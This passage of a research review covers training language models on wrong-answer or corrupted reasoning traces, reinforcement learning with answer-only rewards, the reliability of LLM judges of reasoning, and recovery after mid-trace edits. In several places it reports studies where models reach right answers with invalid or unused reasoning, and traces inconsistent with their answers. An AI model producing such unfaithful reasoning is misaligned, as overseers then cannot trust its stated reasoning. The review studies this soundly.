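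The models often scored higher after training on traces with wrong answers than after training on human-written solutions. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B reached 29% after training on human solutions, 38% with right-answer traces and 40% with wrong-answer traces. However, each GSM8K training set contained only 594 solutions.

The paper gives two reasons. One is that text from a similar model is closer to what the student model would write itself, which makes it easier to learn from. To test this, Gemma-2-27B-IT was used to reword the human solutions without changing the reasoning. Training on the reworded solutions raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 30% to 37%, higher than training on either kind of model-written trace. The gain came from the wording, since the reasoning was correct before and after.

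Their other reason is that many wrong-answer traces are only partly wrong. They describe a set of traces as a mixture,

P_mix(y | x) = λ P_c(y | x) + (1 − λ) P_e(y | x),

where λ is the share of correct steps, P_c is the distribution of correct steps and P_e the distribution of incorrect ones. A wrong final answer doesn't mean that λ is low. The team read ten wrong-answer traces from each of two models and found only minor problems in six of one model's and seven of the other's. They also read ten right-answer traces from each, and judged four and two of them fundamentally flawed. One of the right-answer traces counted the ways to choose four courses, including English and at least one mathematics course. It described overlapping cases, but its total of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 happened to be correct.

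To lower λ, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these into the right-answer traces, trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture, and tested it on MATH-500. The table includes the initial training loss, which is lower when the text is closer to what the model would write.

| Training traces | Best accuracy | Starting loss |
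|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% | 0.86 |
| Right answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

All the model-written sets started with about the same loss, so differences in how familiar the wording was can't explain the drop from 23% to 8%. The untrained model scored 12% with no examples in the prompt, so training only on completely flawed traces made it worse. Training on traces with ordinary wrong answers worked about as well as training on a mixture in which a quarter of the traces were completely flawed. This fits the idea that the model learned from the valid steps in the wrong-answer traces, although the completely flawed traces may have differed from the others in ways the loss doesn't capture.

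Wrong-answer traces were much less useful for Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 14 from 2, 4 and 6 (2 × 4 + 6). Three models scored 16%, 21% and 18% after training on wrong-answer traces, and 36%, 38% and 34% after training on right-answer ones. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the game requiring an exact sequence of operations. In all these experiments, the models were tested on the same kind of problem they were trained on.

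### A larger test of wrong-answer traces

Li and colleagues' comparison depends on a handful of competition problems. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) made a more precise comparison by averaging over 16 answers to each test problem. They had Qwen3-4B solve 3,000 problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Across several models and two training methods, models trained on the wrong-answer traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on the right-answer traces, and 94.7% of their gain over the base models. On tests of science, coding and general knowledge, the two sets of models differed by about one point on average.

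The researchers then tested the models on the problems used to train them. With wrong-answer traces, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 points to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% it reached with right-answer traces, so it had not simply memorized the wrong answers. The researchers also trained two larger models only on problems that the models already solved at least seven times out of eight. These models improved on other problems about as much as models trained on randomly selected ones.

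Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a model how to organize what it already knows. They assume that the errors in their traces are mostly local, such as an arithmetic slip, and that the rest of the reasoning is sound. They did not measure how many steps were valid, so their result fits Chandra and colleagues' explanation equally well. The wrong-answer set was also slightly larger and probably contained more attempts at hard problems, which may have offset some of the errors' effect.

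### When wrong answers teach more than right ones

In one study, traces with wrong answers did better than traces with right ones on unfamiliar subjects. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, trained five models on mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B and tested them on mathematics, general reasoning, planning and medicine. These are the average scores for two of the models:

| Model and training traces | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
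|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, right answers | 53.5% | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers | 53.5% | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, right answers | 72.0% | 71.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, wrong answers | 74.1% | 81.2% | 68.5% |

The advantage of wrong-answer traces was smaller when the models were trained on MMLU questions and tested on mathematics. Wrong-answer traces improved the mathematics average by 2.0 points more than right-answer traces did, but for the two largest models they did the same as right-answer traces or slightly worse. Out of distribution here means a different subject, so the study doesn't test generalization to longer chains of reasoning.

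Tian and colleagues credit the valid reasoning in many wrong-answer traces and the variety of errors in them. They think this variety stops a model from learning narrow shortcuts. In support of this, loss fell more slowly during training on wrong-answer traces. Models trained on them also wrote more words such as "maybe" and "wait" and were less certain about each next token.

Much of the reasoning in the mathematics traces may have been valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team used to assign each trace an error type, labeled 2,599 of the 3,660 as "Evaluation System", but only 195 as logical errors and 27 as calculation errors. If the "Evaluation System" label means what its name suggests, the problem in about 71% of the traces was how the answer was judged. The MMLU traces were probably worse, since nearly half had logical errors. Differences between the problems in the two sets could also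 explain part of the advantage, because a model tends to get harder problems wrong.

### One bad step in half the solutions

When a solution reaches a wrong answer, we don't know how many of its steps are wrong. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) controlled that number by adding errors to correct solutions in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 2 7B on 30,000 worked solutions and tested them on GSM8K. In up to half of the solutions, they deleted one step or gave it a wrong number.

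| Solutions with one bad step | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.2% | 39.1% |
| 5% | 79.3% | 39.2% |
| 10% | 78.6% | 39.7% |
| 20% | 77.2% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 37.7% |

At the highest level, half the solutions were still intact, and the others had only one bad step each. If a typical solution had five steps, about 10% of all steps were bad. The steps after a bad one were left unchanged. For Leah's chocolates, a damaged solution could read 32 + 42 = 84, then 74 − 35 = 39, with the correct 74 still in the second step. Even so, Qwen2.5-3B lost 3.5 points, about a quarter of its gain from training and well beyond the variation between runs.

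GSM8K was also no harder than the training problems, which came from a closely related collection. Small errors matter more on longer problems. Liang and colleagues analyze a case in which each of T steps goes wrong independently with probability p and the model never recovers from an error. The chance of a wrong answer is then

P(wrong) = 1 − (1 − p)^T.

If a model has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, it gets 4% of two-step problems wrong and 33% of twenty-step problems. A reasoning model that corrects its mistakes would do better, but a small fall in the reliability of individual steps can still go unnoticed on a test of short problems.

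In its one noise test on longer problems, the team trained Qwen3-4B to transform strings of Greek letters in three steps, for example by reversing a string or duplicating each letter, and tested it on seven steps. Corrupting 20% of the training steps did not lower accuracy (90.7%, compared with 88.9% for clean steps). But each step records its input, its output and the remaining operations, so the next step often contains whatever the noise removed. In a related experiment without noise, the team left the input and the remaining operations out of the steps the model wrote, and average accuracy on seven steps fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

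### Wrong traces with correct answers

Conversely, a solution can reach a correct answer after poor reasoning. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, built such traces for questions about a supplied text. The first step of each trace names the type of question, and the second cites the relevant fact. One text lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs, and the question is where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace classifies this as a question about what happened "during" another event and cites his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A wrong trace might cite a job at an air force college in 1959, but the answer would still be the museum.

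Both steps were wrong by design, so the training traces contained no valid reasoning. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions and were no harder.

| Dataset and model | No trace | Correct trace | Wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
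| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the layout of the traces and ignored their meaning. But in five of the seven comparisons, the models did better with no trace than with a correct one, so it is unsurprising that wrong traces did little harm. Correct traces improved accuracy substantially only for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where wrong traces kept about three quarters of the gain. Correct traces beat wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons.

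The team also tested whether the accuracy of a model's traces was related to the accuracy of its answers. They found no significant relationship for models trained on wrong traces and concluded that the two are independent, but failing to find a relationship does not prove that there is none. These models had also learned from examples that always paired a wrong trace with a right answer, so a strong relationship would have been surprising.

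Distillation can make reasoning steps worse even when the answers stay right. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a medical model before and after distillation. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of steps with errors rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Developers who keep only traces with right answers would not notice this.

How a model reached a right answer can also affect what another model learns from it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared traces that one model wrote for the same problems with and without seeing the correct answer. Training on traces written with the answer in view led to much lower accuracy on tasks that require a derivation, but not on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where the model only has to select an option. Bhambri and colleagues'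 questions are similar in that the answer usually appears in the supplied text, which may be another reason wrong traces did so little harm there.

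## Reinforcement learning after training on wrong solutions

Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers to problems the model solves itself, so the effects of flawed training solutions might not last. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) fine-tuned a small model on hundreds of sets of solutions, each damaged in a different way, and then applied GRPO. The damage lowered accuracy sharply after fine-tuning but made almost no difference after GRPO.

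### One error, carried through to the answer

The model was OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and the problems came from GSM8K. To make the errors realistic, the team first ran GRPO briefly, collected 601 solutions with wrong answers, and sorted them by type of error. Six types covered 93.51% of these solutions.

A program then put one error at a time into correct solutions. One problem is to find the size of a class in which two thirds of the students have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and 6 students have both. The correct solution is 6 × 2 = 12 students with brown eyes, then 12 × 3/2 = 18 students in the class.

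| Error | Damaged solution | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722; 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 | 15.626 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16; 16 × 3/2 = 24 | 24 |
| Wrong operator | 6 × 2 = 12; 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Right number in the wrong place | 6 × 2 = 12; 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72; 72 × 3/2 = 108 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | 6 × 2 = 12; 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

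The program carries each error through the rest of the solution. When it changes 6 × 2 to 8 × 2, it also replaces 12 with 16 wherever that result appears later, recalculates the lines that follow, and rewrites the final answer as 24. This worked for 6,913 of the 7,473 training solutions.

Most steps therefore stay valid. The number 16 is wrong, but 16 × 3/2 = 24 still follows from the step before it. Even when every solution in a training set is damaged, each one typically has only one invalid step.

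The team varied the type of error (6 options), whether it was in the first or last equation (2), whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong (3), and the share of damaged solutions, from 10% to 100% (10). With one undamaged set, that makes 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 + 1 = 361 training configurations. In a third of the damaged sets, only the final answer was wrong.

### Accuracy before and after GRPO

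The scores are pass@2, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts gives the right answer, so they are higher than ordinary accuracy. After fine-tuning alone, the model scored 43.61% when trained on correct solutions and an average of 13.80% when all the solutions were damaged. GRPO then raised the score to about 60% at every level of damage. The model first trained on correct solutions reached 60.71%, and no damaged set led to a score more than 1.83 points lower, although one had cut the score almost to zero before GRPO.

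Before GRPO, training on correct steps with a wrong answer did the most harm, and training on wrong steps with a correct answer did the least. This is weak evidence that steps matter less than answers, because Misra and colleagues scored only the final answer. A model trained on correct steps with wrong answers learns to contradict its own working at the end, so it could reason well and still fail every problem.

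This may also explain how GRPO restored the performance of a model that scored almost zero. A group of answers that are all wrong provides no training signal for GRPO, so it would be hard to use on a model that had lost the ability to calculate. A model that only needs to copy its own result into the last line is much easier to fix.

Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last, probably because they make more of the later numbers wrong. Invented numbers did the least harm of the six error types. The program drew them at random, so the model may have had no consistent mistake to learn, whereas it can learn to subtract whenever it should add.

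### Eight wrong sums

The team also tried fine-tuning on "form-only" examples, which have three lines and contain a single sum. For instance, a correct example contains 26 + 760 = 786, while an incorrect one contains 655 + 115 = 26.

| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Pass@2 after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight incorrect sums | 69.30% |

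The 8-point difference between the last two rows may be mostly variation between training runs, since there is no obvious reason why training on wrong sums would help more than training on correct ones. The advantage of sums over full solutions is more reliable. Sets of each kind of sum ranged over six sizes, from 8 to 256 sums, and all except the set of eight correct sums led to higher scores than nearly every set of full solutions.

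Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns how to lay out a solution through imitation, then learns reasoning that works through reinforcement learning. They suspect that training on thousands of full solutions commits the model to one way of reasoning and limits its exploration. However, the sums differ from the full solutions in both content and quantity, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The team also suggests that developers may not need to filter training solutions so strictly for correct steps.

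There is good evidence that format mattered. With GRPO alone, the model wrote badly formatted solutions, and the scoring program accepted only answers in exactly the right format. The model solved 80.1% of problems when given 32 attempts at each, so it could find most of the answers but did not produce them reliably. Eight examples of correctly formatted solutions, whether or not their answers were right, could fix much of this unreliability.

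An earlier experiment, which defined form more broadly, reached a similar conclusion. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B to play Countdown, and it reached only about 30% with reinforcement learning alone. It did much better when they first fine-tuned it on traces that included checking results and abandoning failing attempts, and traces with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones. But a Countdown trace with a wrong answer can still contain many valid steps, such as calculating 30 + 25 = 55 and rejecting it as too high when the target is 32.

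Reinforcement learning doesn't always repair the damage. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about videos. Fine-tuning it on low-quality traces lowered its scores on all three tests. GRPO then raised two of the scores slightly, while the third fell a little further:

| Training | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
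| Fine-tuning | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO only | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |

Unlike OLMo-2-1B, this model already followed instructions well, so it had less to gain from learning how to lay out a solution, and bad examples could harm it more.

### Did the reward restore valid steps?

Misra and colleagues did not check the steps that their models wrote after GRPO. Their results could mean that the models reached right answers without valid steps, or that training with the reward led the models to write valid steps again.

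For GSM8K, the second explanation is more likely. A model that writes 8 × 2 = 16 in the class problem will usually answer 24 and get no reward, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards correct working too. The model had also probably seen correct working for these same problems. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report on this family of models, the data for a late stage of pretraining included the GSM8K training set and billions of tokens of similar synthetic problems. Ai2's model page, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, confirms that the 1-billion-parameter version trained on a sample of this data. GRPO may therefore have recovered reasoning the model had already learned.

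The closest direct check is a similar experiment in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), which trained an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO and used GPT-4o to look for errors in its steps. Among problems that the model could solve only after GRPO, GPT-4o found no errors in about 85% of the solutions. But this is weak evidence, because GPT-4o classified only 57.8% of a hand-labeled set correctly.

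Misra and colleagues tested one small model on one dataset, and their test problems were no harder than the training problems. In the iGSM experiments, some damage reduced accuracy only slightly on short problems but greatly on longer ones. A harder test might reveal similar differences between the 361 models.

### Why rewarding answers can favor valid steps

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a mathematical argument that GRPO favors valid traces even though it rewards only answers. Let p be the share of a model's traces that are valid, α the chance of a right answer after a valid trace, and β the chance after an invalid one. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is

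μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

GRPO reinforces a trace according to how far its reward is above μ, divided by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group of samples, the average reinforcement is

- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for valid traces, which is positive if α > β
- −p(α − β)/σ for invalid traces, which is negative if α > β.

Valid traces therefore become more common as long as they lead to right answers more often than invalid ones do. The clean iGSM model easily met this condition, even on its longest problems.

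But the condition can fail. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), another theoretical paper, points out that a weak model may not turn correct early steps into right answers often enough for the reward to reinforce them. The reward also stops discouraging invalid traces once every sampled answer to a problem is right, because all the rewards then equal μ and GRPO provides no training signal from that problem.

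Wen and colleagues observed this limit when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model. After 400 training steps, it answered most of its training problems correctly almost every time. But on the median problem, a judge model still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the right answers. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that on certain hard problems, the reasoning behind right answers stayed poor throughout training.

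### Counting only answers with approved reasoning

Wen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Given enough attempts at each problem, a base model (one without this training) often solves as many as the trained version. From this, some researchers concluded that the training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

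Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base model's successes were lucky. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with 1,024 attempts can guess some of them. The usual measure, pass@K, estimates the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. If c out of G sampled answers are right,

pass@K = 1 − C(G − c, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, replaces c with the number of samples that have both a right answer and reasoning that the judge approves. If 4 of 10 answers are right but the judge approves the reasoning for only one of them, pass@2 is 67% and CoT-Pass@2 is 20%.

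DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with a variant of GRPO. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with it on pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was much smaller on easier tests such as MATH-500, and DAPO-Qwen-32B showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

### Does the judge check the reasoning?

These results depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Wen and colleagues read some of the solutions it rejected and agreed with its decisions, but this check doesn't show how many errors the judge missed.

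Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this with 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They damaged each one in four ways and gave all the versions to the original judge and two larger ones. The table shows how often each judge approved the solutions:

| Version of the solution | Original judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
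|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 87% | about 92% | about 85% |
| Only the final answer wrong | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Same wrong answer throughout the solution | 62% | 54% | 25% |

Changing a number in the middle had no measurable effect on any judge. This may be partly reasonable, because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used the number, and a reader might treat it as a typing error. The last two rows are harder to justify, because putting the wrong answer throughout the solution damages more of the reasoning than changing only the last line, yet both larger judges approved it more often. They seem to check mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agree. The original judge approved most wrong answers in both cases.

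CoT-Pass@K also adds little for newer models. With 64 attempts, pass@K exceeded CoT-Pass@K by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The smaller gap may mean that the newer models reason better, but it could also reflect errors that the judge missed.

The audit doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' main comparison. All the damaged solutions came from Qwen3.5 models, so the audit doesn't show that the judge was wrong to reject so many of the base model's traces. CoT-Pass@K is therefore better evidence that the base model often guessed than that the trained model's approved traces were valid. If the judge also missed errors in the training experiment, more than 30% of the right answers in that experiment may have had invalid reasoning.

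### When a program checks the steps

The maze experiments avoid this problem because a program checks every step. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their models after training them on correct or swapped search logs. These are the results on the kind of maze each model was trained on:

| Logs and mazes | Right answers, before → after | Valid traces among right answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
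| Correct, no loops | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Correct, random walls | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Swapped, no loops | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Swapped, random walls | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

Training with GRPO did not lead the models trained on swapped logs to write valid traces. They had never written one before, so GRPO had none to reinforce. OLMo-2-1B, by contrast, had probably seen many valid solutions before its fine-tuning.

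In the second row, accuracy rose as validity fell. The share of all problems with both a right answer and a valid trace dropped from about 46% to 39%, so GRPO made valid traces less common as well as adding new right answers with invalid traces. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports something similar for problems that combine images and text. As training on answers alone continued, the share of traces inconsistent with their own answers rose from 6% to 19%.

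In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-3B used its traces on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut each trace short at different points and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. After reinforcement learning, the answer depended less on the trace in 19 of the 40 tasks. They also tested whether another model could work out the answer from the trace without seeing the question, and this became harder in 17 tasks. Where both measures ended near zero, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. The model didn't need the steps in those tasks, so improving them would not have increased its reward.

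For eight of these tasks, including rotating grids of numbers and small sudokus, the team first fine-tuned the model on clear traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. Without this fine-tuning, accuracy after reinforcement learning leveled off at about 30%. With the larger sets of traces, it reached roughly 50 to 63%, and the answers depended much more on the written steps. Larger sets generally helped more, up to 512 examples, which is hard to explain if the model learned only a layout from the traces. Training on eight wrong sums may have been enough for OLMo-2-1B because it could already solve school word problems.

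## Changing a model's reasoning while it is solving a problem

To test whether a model relies on the reasoning steps it writes, researchers stop it partway through a problem, change its trace and let it continue. Training on damaged solutions doesn't test this, because it shows only what a model learns from bad steps. When researchers introduce one wrong step, reasoning models usually still reach the right answer if they can already solve the problem. They are much worse at repairing their own mistakes. They also do better when researchers delete their failed attempts or supply correct intermediate results, which suggests that the content of a trace matters.

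### How errors add up

If each of n steps is right with probability p and the model repairs no errors, Liang and colleagues' formula becomes

P(right) = pⁿ.

If p is 0.99, a 100-step solution is right only 37% of the time. Now suppose that the model notices and repairs a share r of its errors. The chance becomes

P(right) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

If a model makes an error in one of every 100 steps and repairs nine in ten of those errors, one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and a 100-step solution is right about 90% of the time. A model that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none would do equally well.

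Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the first formula around to ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p.

A model has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases that length to about 693 steps, ten times as many.

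These formulas assume that errors are independent, so a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next. Real errors tend to cluster in hard problems. If a model never errs on half its problems and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its steps are still 99% reliable on average, but it gets 57% of 100-step problems right rather than the 37% the formulas predict. Some errors are also harmless, like the wrong quantities that the iGSM models later multiplied by zero. For both reasons, the formulas can underestimate accuracy. They can also overestimate it if one mistake makes the next more likely, which Sinha and colleagues tested.

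### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

In one experiment, models received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. On every turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "river" is −15, the total after both is 25. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

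The models also became less accurate in later turns. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically count against later turns. The decline could have come from the conversation getting longer or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

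Accuracy fell somewhat even when the whole history was correct, and fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct history, but they still did worse when the history contained mistakes. Models learn in training to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and the team suggests that this leads them to make more errors when the history is full of them.

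Qwen3 models in thinking mode didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that the models may not have used the earlier answers, since their traces didn't refer to them. Removing older turns from a non-thinking model's context also helped, which is consistent with the second explanation. The wrong answers were in earlier turns, not in the trace the model was writing, so the experiment doesn't show that a thinking model is unaffected by errors in its current reasoning.

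The team also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. Without written reasoning, none of the large non-thinking models managed more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4 made about one in 1,900.

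Extra computation helped much less when it ran in parallel. When Gemma 3 12B answered many times without reasoning, using as many tokens in total as a chain of thought, its most common answer was barely better than a single immediate answer. The model had to work out each of those answers from scratch, whereas in a chain of thought it can build on the totals it has already written.

### Seven edits to nine reasoning models

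Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the most systematic study of editing a model's reasoning partway through, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct reasoning traces from nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each trace at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length, made one of seven edits, and had the same model continue from there eight times. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

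One of the problems is to find a two-digit number that, with a 5 written in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times itself. If the number is N, then 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. In one edit, the researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote that this was not quite right and went back to the conditions in the problem. When they inserted a passage about the American Civil War, the model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to that problem.

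Most of the models recovered from nearly every kind of edit, in mathematics, science and logic. Recovery took extra text. The table shows the median change in length across the nine models, excluding the inserted text.

| Edit | Change in length of trace |
|---|---|
| Correct next step, written by another model | +6% |
| Wrong next step | +16% |
| Random characters inserted into a step | +18% |
| False mathematical statement | +20% |
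| Opening of a trace on an unrelated topic | +35% |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
| Whole trace so far reworded | −37% |

Inserting an irrelevant paragraph lengthened the reasoning traces far more than inserting a false step. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was unusual in a way the medians don't show. Its traces more than quadrupled in length after every edit, even when the edit was a correct next step, so most of its extra text can't be the result of recovering from an error.

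Edits near the start of a trace did more harm than later ones. A trace that is 90% complete has often reached the answer already, so the model has fewer steps left to get wrong and can check an odd statement against more of its earlier correct work.

Larger models recovered more often. In a separate test on logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning. Most of the models below are versions of Qwen trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, so they differ mainly in size.

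| Model | Accuracy after one wrong step | After five |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Recovery depended more on the ability of the model continuing the trace than on which model had written it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued edited traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model recovered on 67.1% when continuing QwQ-32B's traces, only slightly more than the 65.3% it reached with its own.

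### Why these recovery rates are high

Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so that they could attribute any failure to the edit. This selection strongly favors recovery, because a model that can already solve a problem can discard the corrupted reasoning and start again. QwQ-32B, for example, was tested only on problems that a model about a twentieth of its size could also solve.

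The choice of problems also makes it harder to compare model sizes. The smallest model was probably working near the limit of its ability, and a model that solves a hard problem once won't necessarily solve it again. Some of its failures might have happened even if its reasoning hadn't been edited.

Some of the "wrong" steps may have been right. Another language model wrote them, and in the paper's example, that model correctly wrote that the three-digit number is 500 plus the original number, and that this is 12 less than nine times the original.

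Recovery was also not uniformly high. On the logic problems, the team tested adding the word "Wait" straight after each edit. When the edit was the opening of an unrelated trace, inserted a tenth of the way through, "Wait" raised the share of problems on which models recovered by an average of 20.5 points. Without it, then, the models must have failed to recover on an average of at least a fifth of these problems. When the edit was a wrong step at the same place, "Wait" raised recovery by only 0.9 points.

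When the models recovered from a false step inserted into their reasoning, they were still using the trace. Their output often explained what was wrong with the step, and they reached the right answer by rejecting it, which required its content to affect the reasoning that followed.

### The harm done by rewording

In one edit, meant to be harmless, a language model reworded the whole trace up to the cut, keeping every step and its order, and the reasoning model continued from there. Across the nine models, this lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the false or irrelevant insertions.

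Von Recum and colleagues think the rewording removed expressions of doubt, such as "let me check". About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces questioned the reasoning so far, compared with about 7% in the reworded text, and the share stayed near 8% in what the models wrote next. Most models also finished much sooner. After the other edits, doubt rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

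This is good evidence that form affects accuracy, since a model that continues in a confident style checks its work less. Adding "Wait" after an early rewording recovered 3 points on the logic problems, which fits this explanation. But the comparison is uneven, because rewording changed the entire trace so far while the other edits changed a single step. Rewording also lost some meaning. GPT-5.1 judged 93% of sampled pairs of original and reworded traces equivalent in mathematics and 92% in logic.

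### A bad start

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a less reassuring result in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME competition problems and excluded problems that a model always or never solved. They defined the first step as everything before the word "Alternatively", which usually marks a change of approach, and judged it by cutting the trace there and making the model answer. When that early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average.

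This is a correlation, and the first step may not have caused the failures. A hard problem makes both a bad start and a wrong final answer more likely. Liao and colleagues compared problems within three bands of difficulty and still found gaps of 33 to 43%, but problems within a band still vary in difficulty. Their test for a bad start is also rough, because a first step that is correct but unfinished can lead to a wrong answer when the model has to stop there.

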